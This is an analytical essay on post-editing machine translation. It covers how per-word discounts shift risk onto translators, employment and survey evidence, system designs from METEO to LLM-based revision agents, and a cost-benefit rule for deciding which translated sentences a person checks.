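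Medical post-editing requires about as much medical knowledge as translation, but less writing skill if the draft is good. A French doctor with good English might spot *sévères* at once and yet write clumsy French if she had to translate the whole document herself. If the draft is bad, the post-editor has to write well too. The low-skill view is much more plausible for hotel reviews, where few words have a technical meaning and mistakes do little harm.

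In ERR News' *Artificial intelligence is reducing the workload of Estonia's translators*, Triin van Doorslaer, who teaches translation at Tallinn University, asks who is responsible if a patient dies because of a mistranslated medicine leaflet. If the post-editor is responsible, the employer is relying on the post-editor's expertise, even if it pays as though the post-editor had none.

### How a discount moves the risk

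Agencies usually pay for translation by the word and pay less per word for post-editing. A 2018 estimate cited by do Carmo and Moorkens put post-editing pay at an average of 60–65% of the full word rate. *Ethics and machine translation* (Moorkens, 2022) gives a teaching example in which a company sees in its activity data that productivity has risen by roughly 30% and cuts the rate per word by 30% without consulting the translators.

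Even on average, that cut is too large. A translator who works 30% faster finishes a ten-hour job in 10/1.3 = 7.7 hours, which is 23% less time. If she earns 30% less for it, her hourly income falls by 9%. A 23% discount would leave her hourly income unchanged.

A discount equal to the average time saving is fair on average, but it can be far from fair on a particular job. If *d* is the discount and *s* is the share of time that the draft saves, then

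new hourly income = old hourly income × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*)

Suppose a translator charges €0.10 a word and translates 500 words an hour, so she earns €500 for ten hours' work on a 5,000-word text. The agency now sends her two texts of this length, each with a machine draft, and pays 30% less for each.

| | No draft | Draft saves 10% of the time | Draft saves 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | €500 | €350 | €350 |
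| Hours | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Income per hour | €50 | €38.89 | €70 |

Her hourly income falls by 22% on the bad draft and rises by 40% on the good one. Over the two jobs she earns €700 in 14 hours, which is again €50 an hour. The discount therefore costs her nothing if she gets equal numbers of good and bad drafts.

The agency saves €150 on each job no matter how good the draft is. If it paid her €50 an hour instead, it would spend €450 on the first job and €250 on the second, the same €700 in total. But the agency would then bear the cost of the bad draft, so it would have a reason to buy better software or to withhold drafts that don't help. An agency with thousands of jobs a year can easily absorb that cost because good and bad drafts average out, while a freelancer with four jobs a month may get four bad drafts.

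The translator can protect her hourly income by working faster than she can properly correct the text. To earn €50 an hour on the bad draft, she has to finish in seven hours instead of nine. Checking is the easiest part to cut because nobody can see that she skipped it. One translator told the Financial Times about having to rush to keep up an hourly income while being afraid to let an error through.

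Other ways of paying have problems too. Hourly pay rewards slow workers. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) cites a French translator and business consultant who argues that it also penalises experienced professionals and is hard to estimate in advance. She prefers a price for the whole project. Some agencies pay by edit distance, a measure of how much the post-editor changes. The medical post-editor would then earn almost nothing for replacing *sévères* and nothing for reading the correct sentences. Representatives of eight UK-based language companies considered hourly pay and edit distance the least useful methods, though they recognised that word rates can be bad for freelancers.

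Girletti and Lefer surveyed freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland and found that they were dissatisfied more with low rates than with the method of payment. This is consistent with the formula, in which a discount larger than the average time saving lowers hourly income however fairly good and bad drafts are distributed. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that a large agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation and cut this to $1.50 for post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator reported cuts of about 50% per word in legal, financial and academic texts. Terribile's post-editors saved about 40% of the time on average, and at that speed a 50% cut lowers hourly income by a sixth.

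### Less work or lower rates

A translator's income can fall because clients buy less work from people or because they pay less for it. The two are easily confused. ERR News reported in 2026 that translation prices in Estonia had fallen but workloads had not, under a headline about shrinking workloads. The average rate in 2019 was €12 a page, and some public tenders now offer less than €8. The average has probably fallen by less than a third, since those tenders are the lowest offers. A translator paid €8 a page instead of €12 has to work 50% faster to earn the same hourly income.

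Van Doorslaer also describes an oversupply of translators in Estonia, and says that some have lost staff positions and now freelance. This can happen even when the amount of work is steady, because fewer translators are needed if each can handle more pages. Competition among them can then push rates down, even if the work is as difficult as ever.

In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British association of writers, illustrators and translators, asked its members about lost work. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36% of the translators had already lost work to generative AI. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* adds that four in ten had lost income because of it, which could mean fewer jobs, lower fees or both. Books+Publishing's *A third of translators report losing work due to AI* (2024) counts 787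 respondents, but these included novelists, poets and journalists, so the number of translators was much smaller. Most of the association's roughly 12,500 members did not respond, and those who had lost work had more reason to answer.

Employment data avoid that problem. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares parts of the United States where people took up Google Translate quickly after 2010 with parts where they were slower. Translator employment did worse where more people used it. The underlying study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey covers 695 local labour markets. A simple comparison could mislead if, for example, a city turned to free software because its translation industry was declining. The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, which isolates differences in adoption that local demand for translators shouldn't have caused. They also ran placebo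 tests to check whether the method would find effects where there should be none.

The result includes jobs that were never created as well as jobs that disappeared. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short news item, reports about 28,000 fewer jobs than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The study also can't show whether the work became easier or harder, and most of the period it covers came before large language models.

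In an article for Convoco, the researchers contrast the translators' losses with the growth of the American translation industry from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. The industry grew by about 10% while US consumer prices rose by about 18%, so it shrank slightly in real terms unless the figures already allow for inflation.

In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the predicted mass loss of translation jobs had not arrived, but the decline has since become easier to see. The Financial Times now puts translators' share of US employment almost 20% below its peak and their typical wages below the national average for the first time. These figures cover only employees. For freelancers, the newspaper cites an index of online marketplaces showing that new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Some clients must have started using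 the software themselves, without a post-editor.

European freelancers report that both work and rates are falling. The European Language Industry Survey, run annually by industry associations and universities, first recorded an overall decline in both in 2024, among 919 freelancers. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), which Girletti and Lefer summarise, reported worse results. Of 654 freelancers, only 57% earned enough from their freelance work and 23% were considering leaving the profession. Among those with less than two years' experience, the share who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% to 41% in a year. These figures are one edition old, since the European Commission's *European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026 Results* (2026) announced a presentation of the next round for March 2026.

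The 2025 survey doesn't separate post-editing from translation, and 40% of its freelance respondents came from France, Italy and Hungary. Results were better in another European survey, of 600 language professionals in 2024. Rates were rising or stable for about 70% of them, though workloads were falling for 35.5%. But "stable" includes some people who are worse off, because a rate that has stayed the same through several years of inflation buys less than it used to.

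None of these surveys tested what a post-editor has to know, so the nearest evidence is about who does the work. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people take their place. That may mean the job needs less skill, or that agencies accept worse translations. An agency that can find replacements doesn't have to raise wages the way Ford did when his workers left. But a newcomer quoted by the British Chartered Institute of Linguists complains that agencies want only experienced translators and won't train beginners. If correction needed little skill, agencies should be eager to hire beginners, who cost less. Both accounts are anecdotal, and they may describe different parts of the market.

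### Which translators gain

*Is automation changing the translation profession?* (Pym and Torres-Simón, 2021) found that translators' pay varies widely around the average, with some signs that automation could widen the spread further in parts of the market. It also describes translators taking on other kinds of communication work and vouching for machine output.

Medicine and law are usually cited as fields where translators still earn a premium. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* attributed this in 2023 to the cost of errors, since a client who could face a lawsuit over one wrong word will pay to avoid it. Machine drafts with human checking were about 40% cheaper than ordinary translation at the time, and customers responded by having more documents translated. If clients buy 67% more words at a 40% lower price, they spend as much as before.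 Translators then maintain their hourly income only if their time per word also falls by at least 40%.

In the discount example, a specialist can also come out ahead. If the drafts regularly save half her time, she earns €70 an hour at the reduced rate, as long as the agency doesn't notice and cut the rate again. In the CIOL comments, one translator said their main client had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier and now wanted to reduce them further.

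Mindplex reports that translators' wages in the Oxford study fell at first and later recovered as they moved to more complex tasks. That explanation is plausible, but average wages can also recover without anyone getting a rise, if the lowest earners leave. If three translators earn €20, €30 and €50 an hour, the average is about €33. If the first one leaves the profession, the average rises to €40. Researchers would have to follow the same translators over time to show that specialists gain.

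*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a survey in which specialisation and further training were among translators' most common ways of keeping a career going. Most respondents said their work had shifted towards post-editing, and 29.4% of the 197 who answered were thinking of leaving because of AI. But respondents most often described their own field as "generalist", so many of them still have to develop the specialism they are relying on.

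People usually acquire the skill to correct automated output by working for years alongside someone who already has it. Of the 48 Quebec translators who could supervise students, 13 were no longer willing to do so because of AI, ten were less willing, and seven were more willing. If fewer newcomers were trained, today's specialists would be scarcer and might earn more, but fewer people would be able to catch errors such as *sévère* used where *grave* is correct.

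## Designs that reduce correction or make it easier

Unlike paying translators less, a different design may reduce how much they have to correct. Each of these four designs aims to lower one quantity in the break-even formula: checking time, the share of faulty sentences, or repair time.

| Design | What the machine does | What the person does | Which cost should fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the input | Translates only sentences it can fully analyse | Translates the rest from scratch | Checking |
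| Letting the person lead | Completes the sentence the translator has begun | Writes, accepting or ignoring suggestions | Repair |
| Marking likely errors | Drafts everything and highlights doubtful words | Checks and corrects | Checking |
| Adding a second model | Drafts everything, then revises the draft | Checks and corrects the revised draft | Share of faulty sentences |

### METEO and the weather bulletins

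In the early 1970s, Canada's weather translators in Montreal had about 30 minutes to turn an English bulletin into French. Kittredge (1981), in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*, describes texts so repetitive that the translators got bored and made many errors. One of them suggested that a machine might do it. TAUM, a research group at the University of Montreal, then built METEO, which went into daily use in May 1977 and covered the whole country by June 1978.

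Weather bulletins are a *sublanguage*, a specialised way of writing with a small vocabulary and its own grammar. A typical sentence, "Rain today ending late this afternoon", has no main verb. Nearly all the sentences belong to one of five types, such as reports of wind speed or temperature. METEO handled these sentences as follows.

1. The software recognised a suitable bulletin by its code and split it into sentences.
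2. It looked up each word in a dictionary, which marked "rain", for example, as an atmospheric condition.
3. Grammar rules tried to fit the words into a pattern. The commonest was an atmospheric condition, optionally followed by how it changes, where and when.
4. If everything fitted, further rules put the French words in order and made them agree.
5. If a word was missing from the dictionary or the sentence fitted no pattern, the software sent the English sentence to a translator's screen, without even a partial translation.

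METEO rejected sentences it could not handle, which showed people which ones needed their attention. Current systems instead produce fluent text whatever the input.

Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, reports that the weather translators' office had to translate 18,000 words a day, of which about 11,000 were in bulletins suitable for METEO. The system translated about 80% of those, or 8,800 words, without human intervention, roughly half the office's work. Most rejections resulted from typing mistakes or bad formatting in the English.

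The 80% is the share of the text that METEO accepted, not its accuracy. Translators had examined printouts in the first three years to find the system's weaknesses, but they could not reread or correct an accepted sentence before it went out. Thouin thought this unwise. Kittredge considered the output reliable because the rules were conservative, and mentioned only occasional spot checks.

When the weather was dangerous, forecasters sometimes dropped their usual style and wrote full sentences, such as a warning that people in the area "should be on the lookout". METEO rejected these sentences, which made up less than 1% of a typical text, so a person handled the sentences where a mistranslation could do the most harm. *The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation* (Langlais, Gandrabur and colleagues, 2005) reports that translators were still producing weather alerts by hand almost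 30 years after METEO's introduction.

METEO was also fairly good for its users' skills. A rejected sentence came without a draft, so the translator had to compose the French. The office still wrote about 9,200 words a day from scratch, made up of 2,200 rejected words and 7,000 that were never suitable for METEO. But the translators got little practice at checking. They also seem to have preferred the new job. Few had previously stayed longer than six months, but by the time of Thouin's report all but one had been there at least two or three years.

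By the early 1990s, people were rereading METEO's output, which took most of the ten minutes allowed for each bulletin. The Government of Canada's *Translating Mother Nature* describes the current tool as an AI system that learned from 20 years of the translation team's own work. The system proposes a translation of each report and the team revises it, even though the texts are as repetitive as ever.

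The Swiss avalanche bulletin avoids the need to check translations by restricting what its author can write. Winkler, Kuhn and Volk (2014), in *Evaluating the fully automatic multi-language translation of the Swiss avalanche bulletin*, describe a catalogue of predefined phrases with rules for combining them. Software translates the resulting German sentences into French, Italian and English, and nobody proofreads them. Readers who tried to tell these texts from human translations were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. This shows that the translations read naturally, but not that they are accurate. Most of the work is now in building the catalogue, which the designers expected to pay for itself within a few years. Nobody practises translating the bulletin daily any more, and the skill is needed only when the catalogue changes.

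### Why aircraft manuals were too hard

TAUM next worked on translating aircraft maintenance manuals. The documentation for one aircraft contained 90 million words, and the four qualified translators would have needed well over ten years to translate it.

The manuals also had their own sublanguage, but it was much larger. The phrase "swivel joint and door hinge centre-line" could mean the centre-line of both parts, or a joint and a centre-line. "Wing fold logic tree diagram" has even more possible readings. To choose between them, the software needs a dictionary that records what kind of thing each word refers to. Kittredge estimated that a specialist might take several months to write a thousand such entries, and the field uses tens of thousands of terms. At three months per thousand, 30,000 terms would take one person seven and a half years.

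An independent evaluation of the new system, AVIATION, found its translations decent but expensive. Macklovitch (1984) reports that they scored about 80% as high as human translations, but that the system produced nothing for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. Revisers took at least twice as long to correct its output as to correct a human first draft, partly because the printouts were awkward to use. Machine translation with revision cost over 18 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation with revision.

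The revisers earned much more than the translators whose drafts they normally corrected, so AVIATION saved translators' time but used up more of the revisers', the reverse of the saving Babbage had described.

Better dictionaries could have reduced the errors, most of which Kittredge thought had known solutions. But every new sublanguage needs its own dictionary and somewhat different rules. Even if the cost fell to 10 cents a word, a customer would need several million words of similar text to recover the investment. In 1981, Thouin judged that extending METEO to handle rarer sentences was no longer worth the effort. METEO's later developer continued to build a separate system for each customer. Chandioux and Grimaila (1996), in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, describe one for the US National Weather Service, which needed forecasts in French and English during the Atlanta Olympics.

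### Completing what the translator types

Kay's 1980 proposal put the translator in charge and let the machine help. Melby (1984), in *Machine Translation with Post Editing versus A Three-Level Integrated Translator Aid System*, turned this into a detailed design after ten years of work on a system that relied on post-editing. His main complaint was that a post-editing system is nearly useless until its output is almost perfect. He cites a 1980 conclusion by Karl-Heinz Brinkmann that translating from scratch is better even if only 20% of a text needs revision. Recent timing studies suggest a much higher threshold. The *DivEMT* translators changed about 97% of the Ukrainian sentences and still saved time.

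Melby's design divides the screen into two windows. Only the translator can put text in the translation window. The other window shows dictionary entries or a machine translation of the current segment. The system records problems in translating each segment, such as an unknown word, and the translator sets how many problems a draft can have and still be shown. She can ignore any draft that appears.

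Poor translation software is more useful if translators can ignore its drafts. In the earlier example, translating a sentence takes 60 seconds, checking a draft takes 25 and repairing it takes 50. If 80% of drafts are faulty, checking every draft and repairing the faulty ones takes an average of 25 + 0.8 × 50 = 65 seconds per sentence, which is slower than translating without the software. If the translator can recognise a faulty draft in five seconds and translate the sentence herself, the average falls to 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × (5 + 60) = 57 seconds. But a five-second glance won't reveal a fluent mistranslation, so the argument for letting translators ignore drafts is weaker now than it was in 1984.

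*Interactive translation* goes further by updating the suggestion as the translator types. *CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from as early as 1997. With a current neural network, the translator of the steamship memoir could correct "The trunk was full" as follows.

1. The software shows a complete suggestion, *Le coffre était plein*.
2. She can accept it one word at a time or type something else. She types *La*.
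3. The software treats *La* as the fixed beginning of the sentence. It then computes the probabilities of the next token from the English sentence and this beginning, exactly as if it had chosen *La* itself.
4. It shows the most probable ending, *malle était pleine*, and she accepts it.

In the invented figures from the first section, *malle* has a probability of 0.9 after *La*, so the translator only has to type those two letters, while a post-editor would have to change three of the four words. If the software had suggested a different noun, the translator could have typed an *m* to limit the suggestions to words beginning with that letter.

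This reduces repair time, but the translator still has to notice that *coffre* is wrong. She also has to read a new suggestion each time she departs from the old one. In 2014, Spence Green and colleagues compared the two methods, using professionals who translated from French into English and from English into German. Post-editing was faster, but interactive translation produced better texts. They used older statistical software, so the difference in speed may have changed.

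An *adaptive* system also learns from the sentences that the translator has finished. It can adjust the network slightly after each sentence to make the confirmed translation more probable, or it can store the confirmed sentence with its source and use it as an example when drafting a similar sentence. Either way, a translator who has corrected *coffre* to *malle* on page 10 may get *malle* automatically on page 40. But if a car's trunk appears on page 200, the system may wrongly call that a *malle* too, and the translator then has to notice an error that her own correction caused.

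The US National Weather Service uses an adaptive translation system from LILT. LILT claims that translations which used to take the service's linguists hours will take minutes. This is a forecast by the seller, and it compares the system with earlier practice, so it doesn't show how much of the saving would come from adaptation. Staff of the service and LILT also helped write *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025), an account of the programme.

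Interactive translation should preserve more of the translator's skill than post-editing, because she builds the sentence from the beginning and can depart from the software's suggestions at any word. But if she accepts whole suggestions all day, she gets no more practice composing than a post-editor does. A company could easily measure how much she composes, since the software already records which words she typed and which she accepted.

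### Marking likely errors

*Quality estimation* software predicts how good a draft translation is, or where its errors lie, without comparing it to a reference translation. Its scores can help choose which texts a person should check, and it can also highlight doubtful words for someone already checking a text. *QE4PE* tested these highlights with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian and Dutch.

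Of the 42 participants, 24 edited texts in the main comparison, 12 for each language. Six others had corrected the drafts beforehand to provide the human-made highlights, and 12 judged the quality afterwards. The 24 editors all worked on the same 51 documents, which the researchers had chosen because their drafts were decent but imperfect. The text was about half social media posts and half biomedical abstracts. The researchers divided the editors into four groups, each with one fast, one average and one slow translator per language.

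- One group saw no highlights.
- One saw human-made highlights, on words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed.
- One saw words about which the translation network was uncertain. The software made ten calculations with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the probabilities varied.
- One saw the output of XCOMET, a network trained on errors that people had marked.

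No kind of highlight made editors systematically faster. The effect seemed to depend on the type of text. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of editors were slower with highlights than in their own later work without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. Editors may have to look up a highlighted medical term, while they can fix a clumsy phrase quickly. The biomedical comparison is rough because each editor's later work covered only 257 words.

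With the highlights, Italian editors also changed more of the text, while Dutch editors changed less. Italian editors changed 5% of the characters without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch editors changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. The researchers suggest that cultural differences may play a part. Each group had only three people per language, so the Italians without highlights may also just have been unusually reluctant to edit.

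To test how thoroughly people checked, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in each language's drafts, such as a missing "no", swapped numbers and false acronyms. They also had translators count the errors in a sample of 148 segments before and after editing.

| | Draft | No highlights | Human-made highlights | Network's uncertainty | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | – | 65% | 100% | 62% |
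| Planted errors corrected | – | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors, Italian | 55 | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
| Major errors, Dutch | 39 | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |
| Minor errors, Italian | 95 | 79 | 38 | 77 | 71 |
| Minor errors, Dutch | 95 | 77 | 88 | 66 | 104 |

Editors with highlights corrected 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors than editors without them. This is the best result for the highlights, but about 60% of the gain with human-made highlights comes from three false acronyms that nobody without highlights corrected. One of the three had no human-made highlight in either language, yet more than half of the editors in the human-made highlights group corrected it. So at least part of the gain probably comes from differences between the editors in each group.

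The missing "no" is more worrying. It reversed a medical finding, changing "no significant differences" to "significant differences". Three of the six editors without highlights corrected it, compared with two of the six in the uncertainty group, where the software had highlighted the error in both languages. That group left 40% of all the planted errors uncorrected, although every one was highlighted. Highlighting a word evidently doesn't ensure that the editor works out what is wrong with it.

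No method consistently did best on the counts of other errors. Human-made highlights gave by far the best Italian texts but worse Dutch texts than no highlights. With XCOMET's highlights, the edited Dutch texts had 134 errors, the same number as the draft, though fewer were major. One careless or very thorough editor in a group of three could produce differences of this size.

Most of the editors didn't find the highlights useful. Some called them "more of an eye distraction" because the marked words were often correct, and others ignored them and checked every sentence. This was sensible, because an editor who read only the words XCOMET highlighted would have missed at least 38% of the planted errors. Highlights save checking time only if people skip the rest of the text, and these missed too many errors for that.

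With highlights, an editor still gets about as much practice at repairing sentences, but less at finding errors. An agency could preserve her practice at finding errors by showing the highlights only after she has finished her own check. They would then also give her some of the feedback that post-editors usually lack, though she would have to look at the text a second time.

### Letting a second model revise the draft

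A company can automate post-editing by using a second model or giving the first one another pass. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had three professional translators rank five versions of 886 segments translated from English into Korean.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini, with the whole document | 2.22 |
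| Revised by GPT-4o-mini, one segment at a time | 2.39 |
| Post-edited by a person | 2.58 |
| Human reference translation | 3.32 |
| Machine draft | 4.49 |

The translators preferred the revisions the model made when given the whole document to the human ones. Kim and Kim describe the top three as comparable, but this difference exceeds 0.19, the threshold for statistical significance in their own test. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

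But most of the edits were paraphrases, and a translator may rank a smoother sentence higher even if it is no more accurate. The models also made little use of the rest of the document to correct errors. Adding it to the input improved GPT-4o-mini's average rank by only 0.17, which was not significant, and made two smaller open models do much worse on automatic measures. Such a model could easily make the sentence with *le coffre* more elegant without connecting it to the steamship.

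*Diagnose, Then Repair* (Wang and Wu, 2026) splits the correction of draft translations between two models to limit needless paraphrasing. The first lists the errors, with their place, type and severity, and the second may repair only those. Wang and Wu tested this on product texts from Amazon, their employer. English-to-German drafts rose from 86.4 to 89.9 on an automatic quality score, compared with 89.4 when one model did both jobs. Most of the gain came from showing the first model similar segments that Amazon had already translated. Without those examples, the German score rose by only 0.2.

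Wang and Wu then had seven models check 4,031 of the repaired German segments for remaining errors. The models flagged between 5% and 32% of the segments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the most, even though it had made the repairs. Because the models disagreed so much, a company can't use a model's approval as proof that a segment needs no human check.

If the second model removes mostly clumsy errors, the remaining errors are harder for a person to see. The checker misses a larger share of them, but the finished text still improves, as in the earlier example with 270 clumsy errors and 30 fluent ones. Paraphrasing can also introduce new fluent errors. Suppose the second model leaves 27 of the clumsy errors and 20 of the fluent ones. With the same checker, the finished text would be worse than before only if paraphrasing introduced more than about 25 fluent errors, or if she checked less carefully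 because the draft looked so good.

Rankings and automatic scores can't show whether that happens. A better test would be to plant errors in a draft, run the automatic pass, and compare how many of the remaining errors people find with and without the other changes.

Of the four designs, automatic post-editing gives post-editors the least practice in composing. A second model makes the easy repairs, which are most of what post-editors still write. They are left with long stretches of good text and a few errors that both models missed.

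### Seven assistants and one translator

The second model can also suggest corrections instead of making them. CHORUS, built by Wang and colleagues, has seven LLM-based agents that each review one aspect of a draft, such as accuracy, terminology or style. The translator sees their proposals beside the text and decides what to change. In interviews before the tool was designed, translators complained that chatbots rewrite a whole sentence at once, so the translator has to recheck everything to find out what changed.

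CHORUS also adapts to the translator by estimating how much effort each of her edits took, using signs such as pauses and keystrokes, and adding the five most laborious edits to the agents' instructions as examples. The idea is that a laborious edit is better evidence of her preferences than a quick one.

Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators revised GPT-5.3's draft translations of single sentences, half of them with CHORUS and half with GPT-5.3's ordinary chat interface. With CHORUS they took 33.8% less time (95% confidence interval 23% to 43%) and reported a lower workload. Their translations also scored slightly higher on two automatic measures. The time savings grew as they worked through the sentences, which could mean that the tool was adapting to them or that they were getting used to it.

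The researchers compared CHORUS with a chatbot, which requires the translator to write requests and compare long answers. Plain post-editing requires neither, so the 33.8% doesn't show that CHORUS would beat plain post-editing. The researchers also cleared the chat history between trials, so the chatbot couldn't use earlier corrections. They attribute the result to CHORUS as a whole and did not test the agents, the memory and the interface separately.

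Visible suggestions may leave fewer hidden errors than automatic post-editing, because the translator can see each proposed change and reject a bad one. Participants said problems were easier to inspect. But an agent can make a suggestion only where it detects a possible problem, and seven agents built on the same kind of model may all fail to flag *le coffre*. A translator who sees no comment from the accuracy agent could take that as a reason to move on.

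CHORUS gives translators more practice at judging alternatives than at producing them. It also charts which aspects of the text they have edited, and many participants used the chart to attend to aspects they had neglected. The chart gives translators more feedback than most post-editors get, but it covers only the changes they made. If a translator has hardly changed the terminology, the chart looks the same whether the terms were right or she missed errors.

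## Deciding which output a person must check

Even with the best of these designs, someone has to read a lot of correct text. The agency that handled the steamship memoir tried to avoid this by locking the sentences its software rated as good, a fifth of the total, but one of those locked sentences contained *le coffre*. Skipping some sentences can still be sensible, because checking costs money and most sentences are fine, but the agency needs a way to decide which ones to skip.

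### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the probability that a sentence contains an error, *q* the share of errors that the checker catches, *H* the harm an error does if it reaches a reader, and *k* the cost of a check. The agency should check the sentence when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *k*, or equivalently *p* > *k*/(*qH*)

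Suppose a check costs €0.50, the checker catches 80% of errors, and an error does €10 of harm. Checking a sentence is then worth the money if its chance of being wrong is above 0.50/(0.8 × 10) = 6.25%. At a 10% chance, checking prevents €0.80 of harm on average. At a 3% chance, it prevents only €0.24, which is less than the check costs, so the agency should not check the sentence.

The threshold depends heavily on the harm an error would cause. If that harm is €1,000, the agency should check any sentence with more than a 1 in 1,600 chance of being wrong. If it is 50 cents, a check costs more than it saves, even when the sentence is certainly wrong.

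Here is how the rule would work on a text of 1,000 sentences, with the original cost, catch rate and harm.

| Sentences | Chance of error in each | Expected errors | Cost of checking | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 6 | €300 | €48 |
| 300 | 5% | 15 | €150 | €120 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | €50 | €240 |

If nobody checks anything, the 51 errors do €510 of harm. Checking everything costs €500 and leaves €102 of harm, for a total of €602, which is worse than checking nothing. Checking only the 100 worst sentences costs €50 and leaves €270 of harm, for a total of €320.

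Concentrating on the worst sentences may also help the checker notice errors, because people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. About three in ten of these sentences contain an error, compared with one in 20 across the whole text.

The 80% catch rate is probably too high for serious errors. In the QE4PE experiment, professional editors working without highlights corrected only 44% of the serious errors that the researchers had planted. At that rate the threshold rises to 11.4%, so by this calculation the agency should check fewer sentences. If its checkers do miss that many serious errors, though, the agency would do better to find out why.

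The rule also treats each sentence in isolation. A checker who reads only the sentences that the software selects may lack the context to see that *le coffre* is wrong. Reading the surrounding pages would help, but each check would take longer.

### When the quality score is wrong

The agency doesn't know *p*, so it has to estimate it, for example from a quality estimation score. Such a score is *calibrated* if it matches how often errors occur. About 5% of the sentences that the software gives a 5% chance of error should then contain an error.

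Suppose the software gives 200 fluent sentences a 2% chance of error, but 15% of them are wrong. The agency skips them all. Checking them would have cost €100 and prevented €240 of harm, so the agency loses €140 by skipping them. Suppose instead that the software gives 200 sentences a 10% chance of error, but only 3% are wrong. The agency spends €100 to prevent €48 of harm and loses €52. If each error did €1,000 of harm, the score that was too low would leave €24,000 of preventable harm, while the score that was too high would do no damage, because sentences with a 3% chance of error would then be well worth checking.

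An agency can recalibrate a score by having someone check a random sample. Suppose the checker finds errors in 12 of 200 sentences that scored between 90 and 95 out of 100. That is 6%, just below the threshold of 6.25%. But if she catches only 80% of errors, the sample probably contained about 15, or 7.5%, which is above the threshold. Even if she caught every error, the sample would be too small to show whether the true rate is below the threshold, since 12 errors in 200 sentences is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. The agency would also have to repeat the check for each language pair and type of text, because error rates vary so much between them.

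Recalibration can't fix a score that fails to separate good sentences from bad ones. If correct sentences and fluent mistranslations both score 95, the agency can work out how common errors are at that score, but it still has to check all of those sentences or none.

A single quality score can also combine errors that do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a sentence has a 10% chance of a clumsy phrase that does 20 cents of harm, and a 0.5% chance of a reversed instruction that does €5,000 of harm. A checker who catches 80% of both kinds prevents, on average, less than two cents of harm from clumsy phrases and €20 from reversed instructions. The clumsy phrase is 20 times as likely, so a score that mainly predicts how well the sentence reads could easily be low because of clumsy wording, or high when the agency most needs a check.

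Recent tests don't suggest that software can find serious errors reliably. In QE4PE (2025), XCOMET highlighted 62% of the planted errors. If an agency checked only the highlighted text and its checkers caught 80% of the errors there, they would find about half of all the serious errors. Highlights based on the network's uncertainty covered every planted error, but highlighting every word would do the same without reducing the checkers' work.

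Models also differ in how much checking they call for. At 50 cents a check, following the most lenient of the seven models in Wang and Wu's 2026 test would cost an agency about €100 for the 4,031 segments, and following the strictest would cost about €645.

Some kinds of error are much easier than others to pick out for a person to check. A language identifier, for example, can find most text in the wrong language, but it can't find any other kind of error.

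The agency should keep checking a small random sample of the sentences it would otherwise skip. If that is 10,000 sentences a month, checking 2% of them costs €100. Without these checks, the agency would learn about errors in the skipped text only from readers' complaints, and few readers would notice that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

### Risk, value and expected life

Translation companies often have to choose a method for a whole text before there is a draft to score. According to *The machine translator's visibility* (Moorkens, 2025), a rule of thumb has developed that the longer a text will be in use, and the greater its risk and value, the less of its translation a company should automate. Some companies therefore publish raw machine translations of short-lived, low-stakes texts, post-edit machine translations of texts in between, and give the riskiest or most valuable texts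 to human translators with computer aids. Some organisations use quality estimation to help sort the texts.

Most of this follows from the formula. Risk is the harm an error would do. Expected life matters because a text used for ten years has more readers, so an error in it can do harm more often. Value fits less well, because an advertising slogan may be valuable for the originality it requires, and a company would hire a translator for it even if the machine made no errors.

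The texts that machines translate best are sometimes the ones that most need a check. Nitzke, Hansen-Schirra and Canfora (2019) point out in *Risk management and post-editing competence* that repetitive, tightly worded texts usually suit machine translation, but people write warnings that way because misunderstanding them is dangerous. Suppose a warning has a 0.1% chance of a mistranslation that would do €50,000 of harm, and a forum post has a 10% chance of one that would do €2 of harm. If a check catches 80% of these errors, it prevents an average of €40 of harm in the warning and 16 cents in the post. An agency that checked the texts its software rated most likely to be wrong would check the post and skip the warning.

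After the check, the warning still has €10 of expected harm from errors the checker misses. A second checker who works independently and also catches 80% would prevent another €8 of harm for 50 cents, so one round of post-editing may not be enough for the most dangerous texts. Nitzke and colleagues suggest full post-editing for high-risk texts. For very high-risk texts, they say the customer should decide whether post-editing plus further steps such as revision is good enough. If it isn't, or if the steps together cost more than a human translation, the customer shouldn't use machine translation.

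When the risk is low, the person reading the output can sometimes decide whether it needs human correction. Nitzke and colleagues give the example of a customer service employee who reads a raw machine translation of a customer's message and asks for a better one if it doesn't help. This works when the translation is obviously bad, but if it is fluent and wrong, the employee won't know to ask for a better one and will answer the wrong question.

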